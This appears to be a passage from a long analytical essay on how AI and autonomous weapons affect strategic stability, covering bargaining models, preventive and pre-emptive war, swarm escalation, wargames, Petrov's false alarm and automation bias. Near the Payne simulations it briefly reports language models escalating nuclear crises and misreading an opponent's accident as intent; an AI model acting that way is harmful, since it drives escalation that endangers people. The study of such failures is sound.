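Of the findings, the harder strikes bear most directly on private information, because they suggest that people act more forcefully when they lack information. But this result could be due to chance. The researchers made at least six comparisons, and even if the briefing had made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have had about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result. CSIS calls for more players, more levels of AI and more participants from outside the United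 States.

The researchers had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple would have escalated whatever Green offered, and the players could not have reached a deal. This is the simulations' most important limit as evidence about peaceful settlement. They can show something about how people react to a rival whose software they do not understand, but not whether such software prevents agreements.

### Fighting before the gap grows

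Better information does not always lead to peace. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses Britain in the 1930s as an example. British leaders were at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions they hoped would satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede.

A commitment problem arises when two states can see a deal that both prefer to war, but at least one will later have reason to break it. This can cause a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival can demand more, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

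Powell worked out how large the change in power has to be. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are disputing, and A's chance of winning will soon rise from p to p + s. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If B waits, A will later insist on at least what it could get by fighting with its better odds, which leaves B with 1 − (p + s)(1 − d). If both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now when

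s(1 − d) > d, or s > d/(1 − d).

Suppose AI will raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stake, B gets 0.32 of it by fighting now and 0.44 by waiting, so it waits. If war destroys only 4 per cent, B gets about 0.38 by fighting now and 0.33 by waiting, so it attacks. Making war less destructive in this way lowers the rise in A's chances needed to provoke B from 25 percentage points to about 4. If A's power grows slowly, A can compensate B along the way, but a sudden advance in software would leave less time for that.

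The same formula suggests why a preventive war between nuclear powers is unlikely. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so once war would destroy half the stake or more, no shift in power can satisfy the condition. Fearon argues in his 2025 essay that AGI would do little to change this, since even a far richer and better-armed state could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. The weaker state could use decoys, hidden weapons or new delivery methods to protect its ability to retaliate. Fearon therefore sees little case for attacking a rival to stop it from developing AGI first. He allows that an early lead might help a state seize less important territory, over which neither side is likely to risk a nuclear war.

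In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. If B's leaders think A is about to gain the ability to disarm them, they may attack even if Fearon is right that it never will. They may also choose something smaller than a war. Mueller mentions cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, which can be hard to trace and so hard to deter by threatening punishment. B might expect such an attack to destroy very little, which would make d low in its calculation even against a nuclear power. Fearon and Mueller thus disagree partly about what kind of attack a worried government would consider.

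Powell describes another reason to fight that does not require the balance of power to change. A state may decide that maintaining enough forces to deter its rival year after year would cost more than fighting one war to try to eliminate the threat. An arms race in expensive AI would strengthen this motive, and cheap machines good at defence would weaken it.

A rising state can try to avoid a preventive attack by giving up part of its new advantage. Fearon compares this to the territorial compensation that European powers once gave each other to keep the balance of power. The rising state could share software without losing its own copy, but its rival would have no easy way to check that it had not kept a better version. Brundage suggests checking computing power instead. Chips can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who knew what most of a country's advanced chips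 were doing could limit how much computing power was left for secret projects. Brundage thinks this could work for the most advanced AI systems but not for the many smaller ones, so it would probably not cover the software that flies most drones.

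## Machine speed and the incentive to strike first

A pre-emptive war, unlike a preventive war, starts because one side expects an attack within days or minutes and wants to strike first. Many writers fear that faster machines will make both pre-emptive wars and wars that nobody chose more common, but they often conflate two claims.

Machine speed creates two dangers. The first is that autonomous weapons that respond badly may escalate a clash before anyone can stop them. The second is that leaders who fear losing a very fast war will attack first, or will authorise commanders or machines in advance to fire. That fear could start a war even if every machine worked perfectly. Remedies for the two dangers can conflict. Keeping a person in the loop guards against runaway escalation, but a government that thinks this makes its forces too slow to survive has more reason to attack first.

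Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) is a standard statement of the problem. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same argument, says that autonomous weapons can act faster and can leave people less control over battlefield choices. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at machine speed may win sooner but may also lose sooner. A later reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon but makes people more likely to start one.

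### Two swarms and a false alarm

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range in a crisis. Each side's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive to fire. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could be enough to start an exchange, which might run like this:

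1. A's software mistakes a glint on one of B's drones for a launch. It spreads its own drones out and aims some of them at B's.
2. B's software has no record of a launch. It detects drones moving into what looks like an attack formation, so it jams their radio links.
3. A's software treats the jamming as confirmation of an attack and fires at the jammers.
4. B's software is now under real attack and fires back.

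By the fourth step both programs are responding to real events, so correcting the original mistake would no longer end the fight.

Whether such a loop grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose A's software answers any threat with *a* times the force it perceives, and B's with *b* times. One response from each side multiplies the force by *ab*, so the loop grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If both sides respond with 1.5 times the force they perceive, the twelfth response to a false alarm of one missile is about 130 real missiles. If both respond with 0.8 times the force, the exchange has practically ended after twelve responses.

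Speed is not part of this condition, but it affects whether anyone has time to intervene, as it does with accumulated risk. Two governments might take months to exchange twelve responses, but at one response a second the exchange would last twelve seconds.

One side can also stop the loop alone. If B's software responds with 1.5 times the force, A can set its own to 0.6, which makes ab 0.9. But A will then respond to a real attack with less force than it faces. Some defensive weapons largely avoid this problem. Altmann and Sauer note that systems have long been able to shoot down incoming missiles and mortar shells without a human decision. Destroying a shell in the air gives the other side's software little to respond to, unlike automatically firing back at the gun.

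Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test the interaction of two hostile swarms beforehand. Each side can choose how its own swarm responds but can only guess how the other will. This is a serious problem for forces that meet at close range, and for cyberattacks, which also leave people little time. It is less serious for nuclear missiles and bombers, because their flight time gives people some time to decide even if software detects the attack instantly. Swarms also run out of ammunition. A fast clash would therefore lead to nuclear war mainly by provoking slower decisions, for example if a cyberattack spread into the networks that carry nuclear orders and the victim mistook it for the start of a first strike.

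### The crash of 2010

Programs that react to each other have already produced extreme results in commerce. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. If one program sets its price 30 per cent above its rival's and the rival roughly matches it, the price rises by about 30 per cent each round. The price climbed for weeks until one of the sellers noticed.

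In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of their losses within the hour. Altmann and Sauer say that high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, played an essential part. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Paul Scharre, uses "flash wars" to mean conflicts that spiral out of control in the same way, with no means for people to pause them.

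During the crash, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a key futures market for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. Regulators later updated the rules that halt trading across the whole market after a steep fall (Defense One, 2015). A halt works because it binds all traders at once, so each loses little by stopping, but a swarm that stops firing while its opponent continues may be destroyed. Altmann and Sauer stress that a halt also needs an authority that can enforce shared rules, and rival states have no such authority over them.

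Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the crash by cancelling many trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike can't be reversed. Small crashes and interventions were happening daily in markets when Altmann and Sauer wrote, while opposing armed forces have few such chances to practice. Armed forces do have one advantage over traders, because governments can keep them apart.

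Defense One concludes that a person in the loop could serve as a "human circuit breaker". The five-second pause suggests a different lesson, because a machine stopped the other machines. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on a military equivalent, automated firebreaks in their command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Without a referee, however, each state would have to install its own firebreak and trust that its rival had done the same.

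Competition makes that trust harder to build. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber warfare. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. The second claim reflects the same concern, that people will give up control because they fear being too slow.

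### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's until it causes a war. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

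Schelling found that fear need not grow in this way if both sides calculate calmly. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Suppose the other side will attack for no good reason with probability P. Attacking is then worth 0.5(1 − P) on average, and waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P, so waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5.

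If both sides know that P is 0.2 for each of them, both wait. Each can also work out that the other will wait, so thinking about the other's fears gives neither a further reason to attack. Fear doesn't change what either side does until P rises above 0.5 for at least one of them, and then both attack.

Each side's fear increases the other's if it makes them more likely to fire by mistake. A nervous householder with a gun is more likely to fire by mistake, which makes the burglar nervous too. Schelling showed that warning systems can have the same effect. A system may miss a real attack or report a false one, and with the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will generally accept more false alarms. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too.

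Suppose each side raises its own risk of a mistaken attack by k points for every point that the other's risk rises. If k is below 1, an initial rise of one point on one side eventually becomes 1/(1 − k²) points on that side, which is about 1.3 points when k is 0.5 and more than 5 when k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, the risk keeps climbing. The same condition governs the two swarms, although here people make the adjustments and may take weeks to do so.

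AI could weaken this effect by reducing both kinds of error at once. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that recognising a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train a launch-detection program on simulated attacks, and years of accurate performance in peacetime would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a war.

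Schelling also concluded that a state might benefit from paying for its rival's warning system, or from visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A promise to make warning systems less sensitive would be harder to enforce, because their sensitivity depends partly on how people will interpret the evidence in a future crisis.

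### When no settlement holds

A large enough advantage from striking first can cause a war even if neither side is nervous or misinformed. Take the disputed island from the bargaining model, with the same costs of war, a for A and b for B. A wins with probability p₁ if it strikes first and with the lower probability p₂ if B does. A will keep to a settlement that gives it a share x only if

x ≥ p₁ − a.

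By the same reasoning as before, B will keep to it only if

x ≤ p₂ + b.

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

p₁ − p₂ ≤ a + b.

No settlement holds if striking first raises a side's probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. That limit is 0.2 if war costs each side 0.1, and 0.04 if it costs each side 0.02.

| A's chance of winning | War costs each side 0.1 | War costs each side 0.02 |
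|---|---|---|
| 60% whoever strikes first | A gets 0.50 to 0.70 | A gets 0.58 to 0.62 |
| 65% if A strikes first, 55% if B does | A gets 0.55 to 0.65 | No settlement holds |
| 75% if A strikes first, 45% if B does | No settlement holds | No settlement holds |

Powell points out that even in such cases both sides would prefer certain settlements to war. In the middle row with low costs, if neither side achieved surprise and A had a 60 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 0.58 to A and 0.38 to B, so both would be better off splitting the island 0.6 to 0.4. But A could get 0.63 by striking first, and B could get 0.43. Each would have reason to break the agreement, and neither can commit itself not to.

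First-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*. The course notes *Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)* attribute a similar view to Fearon, who thought such advantages usually narrowed the range of possible deals without eliminating it. But when the range is narrower, a smaller disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. If war costs each side 0.1, the advantage in the middle row reduces the largest disagreement that still allows a deal from 20 percentage points to 10.

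Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why autonomous swarms might encourage surprise attacks: the swarms put fewer soldiers at risk, are cheap, and are hard to defend against. In the formula, the first two reduce a + b and the third increases p₁ − p₂. Altmann and Sauer think the combination matters more than any one of them. Autonomy could also reduce the value of surprise, since automated defences react quickly and a force spread over thousands of cheap drones has no single airfield to bomb. Without estimates of p₁ − p₂ for real forces, we can use the formula to identify dangerous conditions but not to judge how close anyone is to them.

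Low costs and a large first-strike advantage also change how a rival responds to a threat. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models a dispute between two players who dislike risk. Under those two conditions, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to be aggressive. Otherwise, it makes the other more inclined to back down, as in the game of chicken. With cheap, fast forces, a show of strength that once deterred a rival could therefore provoke an attack.

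Governments that fear a quick defeat have options other than attacking first. Horowitz expects that this fear could lead them to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to launch. Both can discourage a rival from striking first because they make retaliation more likely. They also leave less opportunity to catch a false alarm, so they reduce one of Schelling's two errors but increase the other.

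### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear war is so destructive that a surprise attack is of little use unless it prevents most of the retaliation. Suppose a government values peace at 0, suffering a nuclear first strike at −1,000, and striking first at −900, because the rival's surviving missiles would do enormous damage. The government should strike only if it thinks the chance of an incoming attack is above 90 per cent. If it could destroy enough of the rival's missiles to limit its loss to 200, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent, and a much weaker warning could start a war.

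States protect their ability to retaliate by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, explain that an attacker must find these launchers and track them until its weapons arrive. AI could help with both tasks. On land, drones could search for missile trucks while software combined their images with other intelligence in nearly real time. At sea, acoustic sensors could monitor narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and software could detect a submarine's traces in the background noise. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to build datasets and train programs that outperform people at tracking.

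*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of articles, suggests that conventional weapons could also prevent or limit a retaliatory strike, which may give states a reason to strike first. Altmann and Sauer imagine small drones damaging antennas, sensors and air intakes. They think the possibility of such an attack would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work.

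Horowitz doubts that better sensing would be enough. A truck-mounted launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover 12.5 kilometres in the fifteen minutes that a submarine-launched missile may take to arrive. In open country, it could then be anywhere within an area of about 490 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking every launcher and redirect its weapons in flight. An attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of fifty launchers has about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 per cent for each launcher, the chance that at least one survives is about 40 per cent.

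Submarines are hard to track for different reasons. Small underwater drones have limited power, radio works poorly under water, and tracking would require a very large number of sensors. Algorithms have improved faster than many researchers expected, but better algorithms do not by themselves extend battery life or make it possible to send data through the ocean. Horowitz calls the overall effect unclear. Some of the tracking technology exists, but the case that it could expose a whole nuclear force rests on projections.

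### Confidence and trust

Horowitz's 2026 article argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume armed forces will act against their own interests, though it does not deny that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Militaries want weapons that work and stay under control, and leaders want to keep decisions about escalation for themselves, so they would need a strong reason to hand such decisions to software they find hard to test. States already plan for losing a conventional war, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. Horowitz makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, because a conventional attack could disable both.

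The strongest reason to automate would be fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Horowitz therefore predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. The United States has been cautious, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may see their forces as more vulnerable, might be more tempted to automate. Horowitz adds that autocrats may also favour automation because a machine cannot join a coup or refuse an order.

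Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead, partly fits the prediction. President Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences. But Horowitz and colleagues calculate that it would take more than a day and a half to reach New York, so it is a poor example of pressure to fight at machine speed. They also note that uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft could reduce fear of a first strike by staying in the air longer than crewed ones. But with nobody on board, a fault or a hacker could leave a nuclear weapon outside its owner's control.

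Horowitz also argues that trust in a technology changes over time. At first people may expect more of it than it can deliver, and fail to check its mistakes. After disappointments or accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With more experience, their expectations come closer to its actual performance. Horowitz illustrates the period of distrust with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading ones then available.

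In nuclear early warning, officers who trust a program too much may believe a false alarm, while those who trust it too little may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz sees the greatest risk when enthusiasm puts a system into service before its developers have solved its safety problems. Slightly too much distrust may be a useful safeguard. The three periods are a rough model, since some technologies improve without a burst of exaggerated hope, and two rivals may be in different periods at the same time.

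This is a good reason to doubt that nuclear powers will rush to automate, but it depends on confidence that AI itself could weaken. If one country's sensors and fast conventional forces made its rival fear for its submarines, the rival would have the motive to automate that Horowitz describes, even if the first country remained cautious about its own nuclear weapons. As Horowitz acknowledges, the states with the most reason to automate would also be the least willing to sign an agreement against it.

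Recent American practice shows this combination of nuclear caution and conventional speed. Scharre and Depp wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work continued, including on cybersecurity for command networks, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Horowitz would expect this of a country with a secure second strike, but it is a weak test of his prediction, which is mainly about how countries with a less secure second strike differ.

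### Evidence outside models and games

There is no publicly documented case of two autonomous forces escalating against each other before people could intervene, though parts of that process have occurred separately. Nuclear warning systems have mistaken sunlight on clouds and training tapes for attacks, but people had time to check. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews trusted a faulty identification, but no machine fired back. The Russian drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia did not trigger an automatic response.

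The Arms Control Association cites the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as a case in which India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not always lead to nuclear war. But people made the decisions, and one case is not enough to establish how large the risk was.

The lack of a recorded flash war is only weak reassurance, because opposing forces at close range have rarely, if ever, both been allowed to fire without human approval. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Scharre said it might take several decades for the pace of war to exceed what people can manage. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the argument about AI and nuclear stability.

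States have gone to war because they feared being attacked first, but rarely. In a 1995 study, Reiter counted three such pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. All three involved fear of an attack expected within days or weeks, and all happened long before any weapon could choose its own target.

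## Reading intentions when machines act or advise

A government that fears an attack has to judge what its rival intends, usually without being able to ask. Rivals at war rely on similar judgments to keep the fighting limited. During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb the Chinese airfields north of the Yalu River, although enemy jets flew from them, and the communist side did not attack the American bases in Japan. The United States also did not use its nuclear weapons. No treaty set these limits. Each side kept to them and watched whether the other did the same, which Schelling called tacit bargaining.

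Tacit bargaining works only if both sides pick the same limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked 42 people to name the same side of a coin as a partner they could not talk to, and 36 said heads. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose noon because each person expected the other to think of it, although 11.40 would have worked just as well if both had picked it. Schelling called such answers focal points.

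In war, focal points tend to be borders, rivers and differences in kind. Schelling argued that "no gas" could work as a limit in the Second World War but "some gas" could not, because the enemies would have had to agree, without talking, on how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, using no nuclear weapons is a better limit than using only bombs below a certain size.

Crossing a conspicuous limit can also reveal intent. If bombers had crossed the Yalu, China could have inferred that Washington had decided to widen the war. That inference is sound only if accidental crossings are rare.

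### What each side expects to see

Jervis's work on misperception explains why such inferences go wrong even between people. A government that thinks its rival is aggressive tends to see a defensive move as preparation for an attack and a concession as a trick. It also tends to assume that the intentions behind its own moves are clear to the rival.

Both problems appeared in a U.S. Department of Defense simulation of a conflict with China. The Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to protect them. The American side misread this as a show of resolve and sent its missile submarines out of port. China then moved its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea as a deliberate signal, but the Americans received no intelligence about it. People made all of these judgements, so misreading is not new. Autonomous weapons add the question of whether anyone intended the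 move at all.

### When an autonomous weapon crosses a limit

Suppose an autonomous aircraft crosses a border that both sides have respected for months. Its government may have ordered the flight, or it may have neither wanted nor foreseen the flight but given the aircraft rules that permitted it. The software may also have failed. The other side has to respond before it knows which explanation is right, and if it responds as though the flight were a deliberate test of its resolve, it could start a fight over a software failure.

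CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) concentrates on cases in which a machine works as programmed but does something its commander would not have wanted a person in the same position to do. A ship's captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and disregard an order that no longer makes sense. CNAS thought no AI system of the time could understand guidance that broad. Language models can now interpret such an instruction, but most drones carry much simpler software. Even a program that can interpret it has to predict what the other side would regard as starting a war.

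Machines may be better than people at keeping written limits. A machine with the right coordinates and working navigation will not stray over a border out of anger or fatigue. Limits that emerge during the fighting, as those in Korea did, are harder for machines to keep. Pilots and captains can notice that the enemy is sparing a certain port and ask whether they should do the same, but a weapon programmed before the war may have no rule about the port.

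How much a crossing reveals depends on how often crossings happen by accident and on what the other side already believed. Let q be its earlier belief that the rival has ordered a crossing, and e the chance of an accidental crossing if the rival has not. If ordered crossings always go ahead, the chance that an observed crossing was deliberate is

q / (q + (1 − q)e).

The table uses illustrative accident rates of 1 per cent for crewed aircraft and 5 per cent for autonomous ones. Accidents include crossings that the rules permitted but nobody wanted.

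| Belief beforehand that the rival has ordered a crossing | Chance it was deliberate, crewed aircraft | Chance it was deliberate, autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

In calm times, the higher accident rate helps keep the peace because it makes an innocent explanation much more likely. But a government that already half expects an attack will be almost certain that the crossing was deliberate, whichever kind of aircraft it sees. Unreliable software therefore produces the most dangerous misreadings in a crisis.

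The owner may not know the truth either. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten of its sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, according to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024). The Navy had the ship, its records and its surviving crew to examine. A government that has to explain a lost drone within an hour would probably have less evidence. It could easily give a wrong answer in good faith, and its rival might later treat the mistake as a lie.

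Software that interprets a rival's conduct can overlook accidents. In 18 of the 21 games in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, at least one side escalated by accident. After one accident, a language model correctly identified that its opponent's actions did not match the opponent's signals, but it attributed the mismatch to the opponent's character and did not consider a mechanical failure. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

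### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people aboard much of its equipment. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly machines to the front. Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020, recounts the main moves:

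1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was not very modern, so losing the connection made little difference.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
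3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
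6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

The one-ship blockade may have been a small, careful step up the escalation ladder, but such a step is of little use as a signal if the opponent cannot interpret it. The later moves suggest that the two sides also lacked a shared limit for attacks on machines. Fukuda thinks China may have considered attacking uncrewed targets low-risk because nobody would die. The United States and Japan found the attacks unacceptable, and their response killed a crew. The first death of a soldier or sailor is a clear threshold, but there is no comparable threshold between losing one drone and losing five.

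To show resolve, players also gave their machines more autonomy. This resembles putting troops on alert, which is a visible change. But a missile defence system looks the same at either setting until something flies towards it.

As noted in Johnson's account of RAND's games, escalation is less likely when people make most of the decisions. Fukuda attributes the reduced harm from miscalculation to having mostly machines in the field, while Johnson attributes it to machines making the decisions. The allies had people making most of the decisions and mostly machines in the field, yet they lost the initiative because China decided when to escalate. If only one side adopts this arrangement, it may therefore find it hard to keep.

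RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation, which are often ambiguous. When the allied fleets pulled back, China's players could see that their opponents wanted to stop. Software might classify the same movement as preparation for an attack, as Johnson fears. But RAND presents this conclusion as an implication of the game, not as something that happened in it, and Fukuda warns that the course of a wargame depends on its participants. The game does show that experienced people can fail to agree on what an attack on a machine means, but a single game cannot show whether a China with human planners would have acted differently.

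### Less forgiveness for a machine's mistake

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, found that blaming the software for a death caused by an autonomous weapon may make matters worse for a government hoping to be excused. They asked American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts considered retaliation more deserved when the weapon was AI-enabled than when the accident involved only human operators.

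This does not contradict Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers retaliate less when they lose a drone, since nobody died in that case, whereas here a machine killed people. The experts may have held the rival responsible for choosing to use the weapon. A pilot's mistake can be the pilot's own, but a government that deploys an autonomous weapon has already accepted the risk that it will make mistakes. If leaders think the same way, they may punish an attack caused by a fault almost as severely as one that was ordered, and learning what caused an incident would calm a crisis less than one might expect.

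The experiment measured what response experts thought an accident deserved, but a president would also have to consider what the rival would do next. Still, the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* notes in its summary of Lin-Greenberg's talk that theories of state behavior often rest on leaders' perceptions of their rivals. A change in those perceptions can matter even if the weapons are no more accident-prone than before.

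### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with crewed ships. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for close encounters between the two navies. It reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

The agreement does not fully cover uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it, and the drone crashed. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, the fighter's conduct would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

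In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would create a forum for states to share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) offers more specific measures for the United States and China, including standard signals for uncrewed craft, areas closed to armed ones, a ban on arming them with nuclear weapons, and a way for an owner to indicate that it has lost control of a machine.

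The last measure directly addresses whether a crossing was ordered or caused by a fault. But a state could order a crossing and then claim to have lost control. The two sides could discourage this by agreeing that anyone may shoot down a craft that sends the signal, and that its owner will not retaliate. A state that made a false claim would then risk losing the aircraft, though losing a cheap drone would matter little.

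In 2024 CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested rules of this kind in a tabletop exercise set in 2030. In the scenario, an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers had large uncrewed forces. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants concluded the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused or cheated. Tom Shugart, who convened the exercise, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to follow them anyway. Adopting the rules would also remove one of the two sources of confusion.

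Such rules probably help more before a crisis than during one. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises they seemed likely to be ineffective once a full-blown crisis had begun. CNAS notes that a state might use its rival's violation of the rules to justify escalating. But even a broken agreement can still restrain both sides. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their border, and when their troops clashed there in 2020, soldiers died, but the two sides fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

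### Petrov's alarm

Machines also influence how states read each other by giving people information about events. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system called Oko reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he had no authority to fire anything himself. He correctly reported a malfunction. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rockets.

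Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the system because it was new, and other operators had not seen any missiles. He also said he had not been certain.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. The Soviet launch procedure suggests that more would have had to go wrong, since the General Staff would normally have waited for proof of an attack. Petrov stopped a false report from reaching people who would have had only minutes to judge it, and nobody knows what they would have done.

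His reasoning depended on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. A hypothetical system might detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. If a crisis has raised that chance to 1 per cent, 91 per cent of alarms are real. An officer could therefore sensibly dismiss an alarm in a quiet year but believe it in a crisis, even if the same satellite fault caused it both times.

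### Trusting too much and too little

If Petrov had believed the satellites without checking, he would have shown automation bias. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The crews of American Patriot batteries made errors of commission in 2003 when they fired on friendly aircraft. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid made both kinds of error and did worse at a monitoring task than people who had no aid.

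More reliable machines can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a nuclear warning system that has worked well for twenty years will therefore tend to believe it when it fails. Horowitz also worries that governments which trust such a system completely may cut the number of watch officers, leaving nobody to question it.

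The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or premature distrust, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to accept it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. If Petrov's satellites had been right, his scepticism would have been the same kind of error.

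The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) warns that leaders who misjudge AI may treat it as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another.

### Experiments on advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, respondents judged ten times whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each attempt. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and respondents could accept or ignore it.

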